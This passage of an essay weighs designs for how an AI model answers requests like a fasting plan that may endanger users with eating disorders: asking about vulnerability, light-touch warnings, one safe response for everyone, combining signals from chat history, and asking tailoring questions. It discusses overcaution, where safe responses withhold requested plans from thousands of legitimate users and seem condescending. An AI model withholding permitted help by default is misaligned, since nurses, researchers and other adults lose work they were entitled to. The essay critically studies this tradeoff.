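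In a second design, the developer uses the base rate to decide how the assistant should respond without an answer. A yes makes the assistant more careful, and a no leaves its response unchanged. If the assistant would have given the plan anyway, as with K = 10, this design has the same result as the gate. When the harm is more serious, as with K = 50, the assistant gives the plan after a no under the gate but not under this design, so the user gains nothing by lying. Honest users who aren't vulnerable also gain nothing by answering, which is unfair to adults who have a good reason to want the plan.

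The added care can be very light. Anthropic already shows a banner with helplines when its classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, even in a story. A novelist who sees it by mistake can ignore it and keep writing, so many false alarms are acceptable. The user also has less reason to hide something if the only consequence is a banner.

The assistant could also skip the question and give everyone a response that is safe for a vulnerable user. Nobody would have to disclose anything, and this is the only design that protects people who lie, people who don't recognise their illness and people whose partner is reading the screen. OpenAI describes a similar approach, "safe completion", in which ChatGPT refuses the unsafe parts of a request and answers the rest carefully.

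How well this works depends on how much a safe response leaves out. A reply about leaving a violent partner can advise everyone to plan carefully before announcing it, and people in no danger lose nothing by reading that. A safe reply to the request for a fasting plan leaves out the schedule the user asked for, so up to 9,500 people get less than they wanted. Some of them will turn to a source that gives no warnings. Those affected include nurses, researchers and patients under medical supervision, and an assistant that treats them all as possibly ill will often seem condescending.

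A fourth possibility is to combine the answer with other signals, such as what the user wrote earlier. Suppose a user has described frequent binges, and that this multiplies the odds of vulnerability by an invented factor of 10. Their risk rises from 5% to 34%. If they then deny having an eating disorder, and half of the users who would otherwise say yes lie, the risk drops only to 26%, so the assistant should stay careful despite the no. A long history with no such sign might multiply the odds by 0.7. Together with a no, that would lower the risk to 2.4%, compared with 3.4% for the no alone.

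These calculations assume that the signals are independent, which they probably aren't. But the method lets an honest adult with an unremarkable history get a fuller answer than a no alone would justify. It may not make the assistant noticeably worse for everyone else. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT notes on earlier warning signs, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The method does reduce users' privacy, because the assistant has to read their history.

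Finally, the assistant can ask questions to give better help, without using the answers to decide whether to help. Before writing about fasting, it might ask whether the user has fasted before and whether it should take any health issues into account, such as diabetes, medication or a past eating disorder. A user on insulin has good reason to answer truthfully, because a reply that ignores the insulin would be useless or dangerous to them. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues also wanted this kind of question. They rated asking what help the user wants at 4.07 out of 5 for importance, slightly above emotional warmth.

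This design gives most people a reason to answer truthfully, but it doesn't help with someone who sees weight loss as a success and wants no advice about it. The assistant would still need to limit what it gives anyone, so the question works best with a response that is safe for everyone, whatever they answer. The user's answer then decides which risks the response explains and which alternatives it offers. If the assistant instead withholds the plan after a yes, users who notice will treat its next friendly question as a test.
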